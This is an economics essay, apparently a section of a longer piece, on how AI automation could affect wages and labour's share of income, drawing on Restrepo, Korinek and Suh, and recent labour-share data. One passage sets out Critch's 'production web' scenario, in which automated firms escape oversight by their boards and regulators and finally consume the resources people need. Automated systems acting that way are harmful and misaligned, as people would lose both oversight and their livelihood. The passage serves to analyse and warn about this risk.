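Alexander doubts that such a loop would form except by accident. The first companies had to sell to people, the next could sell to companies that sold to people, and so on, so every chain should end with a human customer. People should also be the "stockholders of last resort", because however many funds own one another, somebody put in the original money. But he worries that if a hundred layers of firms separate a mine from any consumer, and each layer drifts slightly from what the layer below it wants, the mine may end up serving nobody.

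One reader replied that nobody could replace the consumer. The reader argued that even if AI made almost everyone obsolete, a few million extremely rich people would still own the first AIs, and the economy could change only as fast as people put AIs in charge. This is a good reason to doubt an accidental loop, but only the owners would be protected. They could spend their income on more machines, and everyone else would have nothing to spend. Alexander hopes that governments and charities might give each citizen a few shares. Owning shares would give people a claim on the surplus whether or not firms needed them as customers.

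Even if people owned the whole economy, it might grow too large for them to consume much of its output. Alexander jokes about shareholders ordering glacier water from Pluto. Such shareholders would live better than anyone does today but consume only a tiny fraction of what the economy produced.

Alexander also calls a closed loop "utterly pointless", much as Luxemburg did. Robin Hanson, an economist who had written a book about an economy of human minds copied into computers, objected to an earlier version of the idea. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he argued that Alexander could see no value in creatures devoted to their work. That may be fair for conscious workers, but it does not apply to steel and mining robots.

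### The production web

In Alexander's story the loop is an accident. The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks competition could produce one. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells the story of a "production web":

1. Technology firms sell software that can do most of a manager's job, and companies that do not adopt it fall behind.
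2. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another. With manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, they no longer need inputs from outside.
3. They replace their remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
4. Banks run by people are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail.
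5. People enjoy a wealth of cheap goods. This makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because competition law looks for harm to consumers.
6. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

For most of this scenario, people can buy more every year. Their absolute claim collapses only at the end, long after the companies have stopped needing them as workers or customers.

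Readers who worked on AI safety asked why shareholders would not break the loop, since a company that served its owners could automate completely, join the same network and still pay out the proceeds. Critch replied that boards would tell their automated chief executives to stop consulting them, because consultation slowed the company down. Each board would wish that the others would slow down too, but they would fail to agree.

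This explains why boards might stop following what their companies do, but not why a company would withhold a dividend that its owners demanded. A company could do that only if its owners had lost either control of the machines or the power to enforce their rights.

Regulators might also intervene. In another version of the story, governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either loosen their own rules or lose influence. Shutting the web down would mean civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. An agreement among the main countries would remove the reward for lax rules, and mines and steelworks are much easier to find and inspect than software. But governments would have to act while people still felt they were doing well.

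### Refusing to buy from machines

People could also keep their money among themselves. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two people, here called Ann and Ben, one AI and a single unit of money. Ann gets a benefit of 100 if she buys from the AI but only 5 if she buys from Ben. Ben gets 80 if he buys from the AI and 100 if he buys from Ann. The AI gets 1,000 from using its own services and 30 from hiring either person, so money that reaches it never returns to Ann or Ben.

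If Ann buys from the AI, she gets 100 once. If she and Ben buy from each other, the money returns to her every second period, and her total benefit is:

5 + 5γ² + 5γ⁴ + … = 5 ÷ (1 − γ²)

γ is the weight Ann gives each period relative to the one before. The total exceeds 100 when γ is above about 0.975. It is 251 when γ is 0.99 and 51 when γ is 0.95. If Ann is patient enough, she therefore refuses the AI's much better service, and none of the three can gain by changing only their own choice.

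This small example can show that refusal may be rational, but not that it is likely. Yang and colleagues chose the payoffs, and Ben gives up nothing because he prefers Ann's services anyway. If he too got only 5 from his neighbour, each would refuse the AI only if they expected the other to refuse it too. Millions of people would find such a boycott hard to sustain.

The example also assumes that an agent without money cannot work, so an AI that nobody pays produces nothing. But firms that already owned mines, power stations and robots could keep trading with each other.

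*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, reaches a similar result. In its model, two agents trade in equilibrium only if each can at least double its marginal utility by buying from the other. In some equilibria with more agents, the more powerful AIs contribute nothing to the less capable agents. People in that position would live on what they could make for one another. They might be no poorer than before if they kept the land and tools they needed, but they would have no claim on anything the machines produced.

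## What happens to wages when machines can do all work?

Ray and Mookherjee showed that pay can rise even while labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Pay can also fall, depending on what limits the wage. Suppose total wages are 60 out of an output of 100, and labour's share then drops to 0.1%. If output grows a thousandfold over the same period, total wages rise to 100, but if it grows only a hundredfold, they fall to 10.

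### The cost of replacing a worker

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo derives such a limit in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that people have worked out how to do every kind of work with computing power ("compute"), which is how he defines artificial general intelligence. He also assumes that each kind of work takes a finite amount of compute and that total compute grows without bound. For physical work, he counts the energy used as well.

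Restrepo divides work into two types. Bottleneck work must expand for output to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, and its price stays limited. Crafts, hospitality and customer support might be supplementary, and he suspects academic economics is too.

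Machines eventually take on all bottleneck work. If they did only some of it and left the rest to people, the machines' part would expand as compute grew while the people's part stayed the same size. More machine work would then add less and less to output, and at some point firms would gain by moving compute into the jobs people had been doing. People might still work alongside the machines in those jobs.

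Suppose a product needs planning and building, and output is √(planning × building). Each of 100 workers can do one unit of either. A unit of planning takes one unit of compute, and a unit of building takes four.

| Compute | Output | Wage per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 2,600 | 1 | 3.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 250,100 | 1 | 0.04% |

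Once there are 100 units of compute, all the workers build and machines do all the planning. More planning makes each builder more valuable, so wages rise. At 400 units, a builder earns 1 and a unit of compute earns 0.25. Four units of compute now cost the same as a builder and do the same work, so firms start using compute for building too.

Between 100 and 400 units of compute, output is √(compute × workers), so more compute makes workers more productive. Above 400, output is 0.25 × (compute + 4 × workers). Compute and labour now simply add up, and a worker contributes as much as four units of compute no matter how many units there are. Restrepo shows that the same change happens whatever formula the economy starts with, as long as doubling all inputs doubles output. In general:

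wage = value of a unit of compute × compute needed to replace the worker

For people who can do several jobs, wages depend on the compute needed to do the most demanding one. People in supplementary work that firms have not automated earn less than the compute to replace them would cost, because firms would automate the work if it paid more.

Restrepo's formula also puts a ceiling on labour's long-run share of income:

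labour share ≤ human compute ÷ (human compute + machine compute)

Estimates of the human brain's processing power vary widely. At 10^17 operations per second each, 8 billion people perform 8 × 10^26. If machines perform 10^30, labour gets at most about 0.08% of income. If they perform 10^21, Restrepo's figure for the world's current computing capacity, the formula gives labour 99.9999%. But the formula describes an economy that has already automated every bottleneck, so it does not predict labour's share today. In the example above, it would give labour 80% at 100 units of compute, while the actual share is 50%.

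The ceiling could fall quickly. Trammell and Korinek's figures imply that Nvidia's chips could perform about 10^22 operations per second in early 2026, with capacity doubling about every ten months. At that pace, the chips would match 8 billion brains in about 14 years, at which point the ceiling would be 50%. With their lower estimate for the brain, 10^15 operations per second, it would take about 8 years.

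But the brain's processing power may be a poor guide to the compute a job needs. A calculator does arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the processing power a person's brain uses. If AI proves similarly efficient at accounting or surgery, the wage ceiling in those jobs will be far lower. Restrepo assumes that the compute needed for each job eventually stops falling, at some level above zero.

### Wages before, during and after

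Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI. Some workers could set up a zone without AI and produce as they did before. In a competitive economy, moving them there cannot raise total output, so they must add at least as much where they are as they would in the zone. The argument fails if the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for scarce land or energy.

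Restrepo compares total wages with those in an economy without compute, so pay can still fall far below a later peak. Suppose nobody in the example knows how to automate building until compute has reached 10,000. Builders are then so scarce that each earns 5. When the method arrives, output jumps from 1,000 to 2,600 and the wage drops to 1. That is still twice the original 0.5, but builders used to earning 5 would feel worse off, especially if they had mortgages.

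Restrepo calls this an algorithm-binding transition because a lack of know-how limits automation. If compute is the limit instead, firms automate each job only when it becomes worthwhile, and total wages rise smoothly to their final level. Pay in particular occupations may still fall at times.

### When better technology must raise wages

Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning, economists at the London School of Economics, reach a more hopeful result in *Robot arithmetic* (2019). They show that new technology raises average wages if investment goods, such as machines, become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Most data suggest that this has been happening.

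The result assumes competition, constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output) and a constant interest rate, at which savers supply as much capital as firms want. In an earlier version, Caselli and Manning (2017) give a short proof for an economy with one good and one kind of worker. Suppose the economy produces 100 using capital worth 400, which costs 10% a year in interest and wear. Capital gets 40 and workers get 60. A new technology then raises output to 110 with the same inputs. Capital still costs 40, so workers get 70. If firms add more capital, it earns only what it adds to output, so it doesn't reduce what workers get.

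With many kinds of workers, some may lose, but at least one kind must gain. If people can move freely between occupations, they all gain.

Self-replicating machines undermine the assumption of a constant interest rate, because competition pushes the rate up towards the return on using machines to make more machines, as in von Neumann's model. If the cost of capital in the example rises from 10% to 14%, 56 of the 110 goes to capital and 54 to workers, which is less than they had before. Caselli and Manning recognise that a higher interest rate could lower wages, and although they see no clear reason why technology would raise it, self-replication seems to be a good one.

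Caselli and Manning also consider robots that are identical to people. In their model, wages and prices would fall to zero, an outcome they call "total abundance". They add that no economy could reach this outcome instantly, and that studying the transition would need a different model.

### Taking equipment away from workers

Acemoglu (2024) explains that under constant returns and competition, more capital raises wages as long as it does not change the techniques firms use. Trammell and Korinek give a simple case in which better robots do change those techniques. In their example, capital can be either equipment, which people use, or robots, which work alone.

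Suppose there are 100 workers and 2,500 units of capital. Workers with equipment produce √(equipment × workers), and a robot produces a fixed amount by itself. While that amount is 0.1 or less, all the capital goes into equipment. Output is 500 and each worker earns 2.5. Robots then improve until each produces 0.25. Owners turn equipment into robots until the last unit of equipment also earns 0.25, which leaves only 400 units for the workers:

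| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 2,500 | 400 |
| Robots | 0 | 2,100 |
| Output | 500 | 725 |
| Wage per worker | 2.5 | 1 |
| Labour share | 50% | 14% |

Output rises by 45% and the wage falls by 60%. Saving more does not help the workers, because all the additional capital becomes robots. In this example, wages rise only if workers' productivity improves faster than the robots'.

Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots in an economy with only one type of capital to immigration. Newcomers with the same skills leave wages unchanged once capital has grown to match the larger workforce, and newcomers with different skills raise total wages for the existing population. The equipment example has a different outcome because robots there compete with people for capital as well as for jobs.

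### A race between automation and capital

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates how wages change on the way to full automation. In its model, output combines many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. People can do all of these tasks, and capital can do the ones already automated.

Automating a task has two effects on wages. It raises output, because plentiful capital replaces scarce labour in that task. But it also crowds people into the tasks that remain. Wages stay above the return on capital as long as:

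capital per worker > automated tasks ÷ remaining tasks

For wages to stay above what a unit of capital earns, each worker needs more than 1 unit of capital when machines can do half of all tasks, more than 9 when they can do 90%, and more than 99 when they can do 99%. If capital grows too slowly, there are more workers than needed for the tasks that only people can do, so some go back to tasks that machines can also do. Everyone's wage then falls to what a unit of capital earns.

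Korinek and Suh chose their parameters to give labour 66% of income at the start, when machines can do 61% of tasks. These parameters imply a starting wage of about 1.40. In the baseline scenario, full automation takes 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse to 0.5, 64% below their starting level, before machines can do the last task. Output then grows by 18% a year while the wage stays at 0.5. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three.

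Rising wages may therefore be a poor guide to future wages. In a separate example with plentiful capital and tasks that are even harder to substitute, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%.

In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large group of tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse at first, then start to rise by about year nine, when there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

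If some tasks always remain for people, the outcome depends on how quickly machines take over the others. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, their formulas give these long-run growth rates:

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Output growth | Wage growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% |
| 15% | 18% | 6% |
| Over 18% | 18% | None, after a fall to 0.5 |

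Faster automation is good for workers up to a rate of 9%. At 12%, pay still doubles about every six years, but labour's share shrinks towards zero. Above 18%, workers lose in both pay and share.

These are averages, and workers differ in the hardest task they can do. When Korinek and Suh account for these differences, a shrinking group at the top may earn more and more while most people's pay falls to the return on capital.

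Trammell and Korinek accept that wages would probably rise at first but object that the endpoint of 0.5 depends on the calibration. Korinek and Suh assume that one worker and one unit of capital do equal amounts of any automated task. Current data cannot confirm this, because machines do not yet do the tasks in question. If a machine needed four units of capital to match one worker, the model could fit today's wages and output equally well, but the final wage would be 2.0, higher than at the start. The missing number, how much machinery it takes to replace a person, is similar to the one in Restrepo's ceiling.

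The simulations also assume that technology improves only through automation. In a second version of his model, Restrepo lets machines do research, which raises the productivity of both compute and people. Suppose compute grows 30% a year and each 3% of growth in compute allows 1% of growth in technology, in line with one estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find. Output then grows about 40% a year and wages 10%. Labour's share still goes to zero, but pay doubles about every seven years. Korinek and Suh likewise find that automated research can restart wage growth after a collapse.

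This depends on what the research improves. Better medicines or cheaper building materials would let a day's wage buy more. Research that only made robots better at replacing people could lower wages, as in the equipment example. I think what the research improves matters more for pay than whether machines take over the last task in 5 years or 20.

### Comparative advantage

The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that people could have well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. His argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in what they do least badly relative to their other options. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary, because typing would take time away from making deals.

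In his main example, a certain amount of compute can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. An appointment with a human doctor is worth $200. Using the compute for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering work to gain $1,000 of medical care, so the AI should do the engineering and the human doctor should see the patient.

Unlike the venture capitalist, who cannot copy himself, an AI company can add capacity by installing more chips. Suppose the compute for one more AI appointment costs $300. Firms will keep adding compute until the least valuable use of that much compute is worth only $300, and AI will do both the engineering and the medicine. If five human appointments are as good as one from the AI, a human can now charge at most $60 per appointment. If the cost of compute falls to $50, the limit falls to $10.

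The value of one more unit of compute protects a worker, and it need not rise just because total output does. Smith anticipated the objection that compute would become cheap, and replied that greater abundance makes society richer, which raises demand for AI and therefore raises, without limit, the cost of diverting it from its best use. In the planning and building example, however, output rises more than a thousandfold as compute grows from 400 to 1,000,000, yet a unit of compute is worth 0.25 throughout.

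Restrepo makes a related point about trade between countries, where the principle of comparative advantage was first applied. When two countries trade two goods and one country is much larger, it may produce both, and its costs then set their relative price. The small country still gains from specialising, but it has to accept that price. In an economy full of machines, people are in the small country's position and have to accept prices set by the machines' costs.

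When he reposted the essay in 2026, Smith stressed that he was describing a possibility that would require limits on AI that do not apply to people. He suggested restricting the land and energy available to data centres. He had also argued that compute might stay scarce even without such limits, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. But chip factories have also become far more productive. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and has grown about another thousandfold since then.

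Comparative advantage implies that there is something useful for people to do, but it does not determine what the work will pay, as *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that the pay could be below subsistence. Hiring someone also has costs beyond the wage. If a worker adds $10 an hour but needs $15 an hour of supervision, nobody will offer the job.

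### Work that has to be human

The wage ceiling disappears if buyers will not accept a machine in place of a person, however good the machine is. Trammell and Korinek report Korinek's conjecture that this may remain true of childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and human oversight of AI. The economist Alex Imas predicts in *What will be scarce?* that a rising share of spending will go to a "relational sector", where the human provider is part of what makes the product valuable.

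Restrepo is more sceptical about the value of the human touch. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a vastly better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. Probably few would, but parents who want a good diagnosis may still want a person to look after the child. The argument for services provided by people is strongest where customers are paying mainly for the person, as at a concert or a football match.

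To hold up labour's share, spending on human services would have to grow as fast as the whole economy, almost entirely through higher prices. As in Ray and Mookherjee's model, this fails if buyers respond strongly to price. Suppose human services start at 20% of consumer spending. Machine-made goods then become 100 times more plentiful while the hours of human service stay the same. The table shows the result for three elasticities of substitution between the two:

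| Elasticity of substitution | Human services' share of consumer spending | Price of an hour, in machine-made goods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | 10,000 times higher |
| 1 | 20% | 100 times higher |
| 2 | 2.4% | 10 times higher |

In the bottom row, people who sell these services can buy ten times as many machine-made goods as before, even though the share of spending that goes to their services has collapsed. Human services could therefore provide a good income even as labour's share falls.

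Consumer spending is also only part of output. If owners reinvest half of output in more machines, spending on human services cannot exceed the other half. Even in the top row, it would be only 48% of output. To keep labour's share at 60%, consumption would have to stay above 60% of output, and nearly all of it would have to be spent on people's work.

Tastes might shift towards human services as people get richer, which the table does not allow for. Imas argues in *What Will Be Scarce?*, according to Velikov's summary, that people value some things partly because others want them and cannot have them, and that more goods do not satisfy this desire. Velikov also mentions an art experiment in which AI involvement destroyed the premium for exclusivity. That suggests buyers care who made a picture, but it does not show whether they would spend most of a much larger income on such things.

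The history of horses is a more encouraging precedent for human labor than it is usually taken to be. Trammell and Korinek note that total real spending on horses has risen and fallen since motor vehicles arrived, without approaching zero. But if spending stays level while the economy grows, it becomes a smaller share of the economy.

Societies could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing after full automation becomes possible. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth prevents wages from collapsing but eventually gives up nearly all the output that full automation would have allowed.

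Such jobs may also be hard to protect from automation. If AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, defendants might demand them. A robot priest might learn to make occasional mistakes, as a human would, so that the congregation could not tell it was a robot.

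## Is labour's share already falling, and how close are machines to making more machines unaided?

American workers now receive 53.0% of nonfarm business output, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series began in 1947. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) shows that the share stayed close to 63% for much of the post-war period. The long decline began in the early 2000s, two decades before ChatGPT's release.

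Even so, an hour's pay in nonfarm business bought 11% more in the third quarter of 2026 than in 2017, while output per hour grew by 22%. The Bureau's indexes imply that the labour share fell from about 56.5% to 53.0% over that period, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap. The other third arose because consumer prices rose faster than the prices of what firms produce.

The last year followed the same pattern. The labour share fell by 1.6%, or about 0.9 of a percentage point, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), while real hourly pay rose by 1.0%. Workers could buy a little more, but a larger share of income went to owners.

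The worldwide decline is much smaller. The UN Statistics Division's *Reduced inequalities* puts labour's share of global GDP at 53.0% in 2015 and 52.6% in 2025, a difference worth $196 a year per worker after adjusting for purchasing power in each country. The share rose in Central and Southern Asia. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024) reports an earlier calculation by the International Labour Organization (ILO) that labour income grew by 53% while productivity grew by 58%.

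### What the labour share counts

A self-employed plumber earns one income from her work, her van and her tools, and statisticians have to split it between labour and capital. The Bureau assumes that her labour earns the same per hour as that of employees in her sector. If she works 2,000 hours and employees cost $45 an hour, $90,000 of her income counts as labour income. If the business makes $120,000, the remaining $30,000 is capital income. If it makes $70,000, her capital income is minus $20,000.

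According to Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), the global series comes from the ILO and also includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn by working. That estimate matters most in countries where many people farm their own land or run market stalls. The ILO series covers all of GDP, whereas the Bureau's covers about three-quarters of the American economy, so it is a coincidence that both have stood at 53.0%.

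Housing also affects the two series differently. GDP includes the rent homeowners would pay if they rented their homes, and almost none of that is pay for work. A rise in rents can therefore lower labour's share of GDP even if nothing changes inside firms. The Bureau leaves owner-occupied homes out of its figures, so they cannot explain the fall there.

Higher depreciation can lower labour's share of output without making owners better off. Suppose output is 100, wages are 55 and equipment worth 15 wears out. Workers get 55% of output, or 65% of what remains after replacing the equipment. Firms then switch to computers, which wear out sooner, so depreciation rises to 20 and wages fall to 53. Labour's share of output falls by two points, but its share of what remains after replacement rises to 66%.

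Taxes on sales and imports cause a similar problem, because neither workers nor owners receive them. If wages are 54 out of an output of 100, the official labour share is 54%. New customs duties that add 2 to prices would raise measured output to 102 and lower the share to 52.9%, although workers and owners would each receive what they did before. The economist Joel Prakken removes these taxes in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026). On his measure, labour's share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022, and it had not fallen further by the first quarter of 2026.

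Prakken's data stop just before another drop. The Bureau's indexes imply that the official share fell by about one point between the first and third quarters of 2026. Most of the fall came in the second quarter, when firms' output prices rose at an annual rate of 7.0% and labour costs per unit of output at only 1.9%. Automation doesn't work that fast, but oil had pushed up prices and wages had not caught up. The global labour share also fell most steeply in 2023, at the peak of post-pandemic inflation, and has since recovered somewhat as wages caught up.

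The labour share also moves with the business cycle. Before 2000, the American share typically rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008, the late rise did not happen. Liberty Street Economics finds that the path since the pandemic, with a fall of 1.6 points from the pre-pandemic level, looks more like the older pattern. It finds little evidence that this episode will turn out differently from earlier ones.

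### Explanations for the decline

Economists have blamed cheaper machines for the fall in labour's share more than most other causes. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2013) found that the share had been falling since the early 1980s in most countries and industries, and attributed about half of the decline to the falling price of investment goods such as computers. Labour's share fell more in countries and industries where the price of investment goods fell faster, which implies an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25, according to *Trends in Factor Shares*.

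Suppose labour starts with 60% of income and the cost of capital falls by 10% relative to wages. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25, firms use about 14% more capital per worker, which more than offsets the lower price, so labour's share falls to 59.4%. If the elasticity is 0.6, they use only 6.5% more, which doesn't offset the lower price, so labour's share rises to 61%.

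Robots are a more direct test because they take over particular tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local labour markets in the United States that had adopted industrial robots to different degrees. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises their finding that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the fraction of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. On a salary of $50,000, that wage loss is $210 a year. Evidence of an absolute loss like this is rarer than evidence of a falling share.

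A different explanation is the growth of very large firms, often called superstar firms. Suppose two firms of equal size supply an industry, and one pays 70% of its output in wages while the other pays 40%. Labour's share in the industry is 55%. If the second firm grows until it has four-fifths of the market, the share falls to 46%, even if neither firm automates anything or cuts anyone's pay. Ray and Mookherjee credit this explanation to David Autor, an economist at MIT, and his colleagues.

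The Fed economists' results are consistent with both superstar firms and automation as explanations. The economists split the decline into changes within industries and shifts of output between industries, such as from health care, where pay takes a large share, to manufacturing, where it takes a smaller one. In each of the last three downturns, virtually all of the decline happened within industries. That rules out changes in what Americans buy as the main explanation, but the calculation can't distinguish automation from one firm overtaking another in the same industry.

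In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (2022), the Princeton economists Gene Grossman and Ezra Oberfield reviewed research on technology, globalisation, market power, weaker unions and the changing workforce as explanations for the decline. They concluded that the papers together explain it "many times over". They found more than 12,000 publications from the previous decade that mentioned both the labour share and a decline, but still saw no consensus.

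The estimates add up to too much partly because the causes overlap. Cheap computers may let a retailer automate its warehouses, which helps it outgrow its rivals and so weakens the union at a competing chain. Studies of computers, large firms and unions could each attribute the same fall in labour's share to a different cause.

Comparisons between places or industries also miss effects that reach all of them at once. If labour's share falls by three points where firms adopt robots and by one point elsewhere, the comparison gives a robot effect of two points. But robots may also have caused the one-point fall elsewhere, for example if displaced workers went there to look for jobs. Or robots may have made other regions richer by lowering prices, in which case two points is too high. Comparing regions can't distinguish these cases without assumptions about how people and goods move between them.

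Gregory Daco, the chief economist of EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent gains in American productivity mostly predate AI. In *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026), he attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, slower hiring and capital spending. In his view, AI has so far concentrated the gains in fewer firms. He sees no reason why labour's share should stop falling at 50%.

### Capital and labour as complements

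Karabarbounis and Neiman's elasticity of 1.25 is unusual. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. It found very robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. As indirect evidence, Trammell and Patel add that among countries with equally advanced technology, capital tends to receive a smaller share of income where there is more capital per worker. They also note that inventors mostly try to save labour, which would make little sense if labour were not the scarce input.

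Trammell and Patel point to work by the economist Matthew Rognlie on Britain and France. When he removed housing and corrected for depreciation and the changing price of capital goods, the capital stock and capital's share of income moved in opposite directions, as they should if capital and labour are complements. Without these adjustments, the two countries look like an exception, because capital relative to output and capital's share of income were both lower in the middle of the twentieth century, as if capital and labour were substitutes.

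The decline since 2000 is then hard to explain by capital accumulation alone. Ray and Mookherjee offer a possible explanation with a model in which equipment and labour can be complements in every industry while the economy as a whole behaves as if capital replaced labour easily.

If a bakery needs one baker for each oven, a second oven is useless without a second baker, and the elasticity of substitution between ovens and bakers is zero. Once a robot baker becomes available, the bakery still needs one baker per oven, but it can buy both, and labour's share falls as it does so. Estimates of this elasticity from past decades mostly measure how well equipment such as ovens replaces workers, so they contain little information about machines that do the workers' own jobs. Trammell and Patel think capital and labour have been complements throughout history, but they expect AI to end that.

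### How a falling share can raise wages

A decline in labour's share may have raised workers' wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that it accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They prove that, under competition and constant returns, wages are highest at a particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When labour's share is above that level, automation lowers it and raises wages.

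The reasoning is easiest to follow with a formula simpler than theirs, in which output per worker is k^(capital share) and k is the amount of capital per worker. With k at 10, the results are these:

| Labour share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.51 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 1.58 |
| 43% | 3.7 | 1.60 |
| 30% | 5.0 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 0.79 |

Workers gain as their share falls from 60% to 43%, because output grows faster than the share shrinks. Below 43% they lose, and when their share reaches 10%, the wage is about half its starting level.

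Autor and Kausik estimate that labour's share is above the level that maximises wages in the United States and the eleven other industrialised countries they examined. More automation should therefore raise pay in those countries. This conclusion depends heavily on how capital per worker is measured. In the simple formula, with 5 units of capital per worker instead of 10, the wage would peak at a labour share of 62%, and any fall from 60% would lower it. Their result also concerns only the next steps of automation. As the bottom row of the table illustrates, it does not imply that wages would hold up in an economy where labour's share approaches zero.

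### The effect of AI so far

Few studies separate AI from other technology, and those that do disagree about whether it raises or lowers labour's share. In *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025) compared regions by the number of AI patents their inventors produced, and found that each doubling went with a fall of 0.5% to 1.6% in a region's labour share. Altogether, AI may have lowered the share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points from an average of 52%. Highly and moderately educated workers lost most, through lower pay rather than fewer jobs.

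That is a very small effect, but the study's design could miss a larger one. A region that patents a new AI system may sell it everywhere, so the effect on workers would appear in regions without patents. The patents also predate generative AI.

*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share*, by Zhu, Chen and Zhang, found the opposite in China. They searched listed companies' annual reports from 2008 to 2022 for 221 AI terms and compared the counts with each company's spending on staff. Companies that mentioned AI more paid a larger share of revenue to workers, apparently because they hired more skilled people.

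However, Zhu and his co-authors' main estimate is hard to accept. They link a rise of 10 percentage points in "AI intensity" to a rise of 2.3 points in labour's share. That share averages only 13% because they divide by revenue rather than value added. If a 10-point rise means 0.1 on their index, an increase of one standard deviation would raise the share by about 28 points, roughly twice its average. Managers also use annual reports to advertise, and a company that often writes about AI may simply be growing and hiring.

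American companies report little effect on employment yet. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) find that 66% of firms use AI to help people with their tasks and that 2% have reduced employment. But firms that build AI into whole business functions, or invest in it for their operations, tend to have falling employment. After controlling for this deeper use, they find no such link for individual workers' use of AI. The overall effect may therefore be small because few firms have gone beyond using AI to help people with their tasks.

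Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and likewise found little sign of near-term job losses across the economy. Larger companies expected AI to shrink their workforces, smaller ones expected modest growth, and routine clerical work was in decline.

The typical firm in the survey had not bought much equipment either. Baslandze and colleagues say that adopting AI mostly involves renting it. Renting affects where the income appears. If an accounting firm replaces 10 in wages with a subscription costing 6, its own capital does not grow, and part of the 6 becomes profit at an AI company, perhaps in another country. A study of accounting firms alone would miss that profit.

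### Research without researchers

A machine economy needs designs for better machines as well as the machines themselves. AI systems already write software and do part of the research on their own successors. Even if they did all of that research, progress might still depend on how many chips they had for experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well AI companies can replace computing power with researchers' thinking. The elasticity of substitution is 2.58 when computing power is measured as total research compute, so the two replace each other easily. It is about zero when the measure is how many experiments on the scale of the newest models that compute could run, so more thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

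Suppose AI multiplies the amount of thinking by ten while the stock of chips stays the same, and thinking and compute have equal weight. Research then increases 4.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, but not at all if it is zero. The two measures differ because the newest models keep getting larger, so the price of a full-scale experiment has risen faster than researchers' pay.

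Neither estimate is obviously right. Researchers learn a lot from small experiments, which favours the first, but some results appear only at full scale. The data also come from companies whose researchers were people, so the estimates may not hold for automated research. If the elasticity is near zero, automating research would not be enough to set off rapid growth, because machines would also have to build the chips, power stations and data centres.

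### Factories that still need people

In the industries that make physical things, the United States has hardly reduced its need for human work in nine years. The table gives the change between 2017 and the third quarter of 2026 in the figures of the Bureau of Labor Statistics:

| Sector | Output | Hours worked | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonfarm business | +29.1% | +5.9% | +21.9% |
| Manufacturing | +0.5% | 0.0% | +0.6% |
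| Durable goods, including machinery | +1.4% | +0.2% | +1.2% |

The Bureau measures factory output differently, so the first row is not strictly comparable with the other two. Still, an hour of factory work yields only about as much as it did in 2017. In the most recent year, output of durable goods grew by 3.8% and hours by 1.9%, so about half of the growth came from more human work. If machines were starting to make machines unaided, output would be rising while hours fell.

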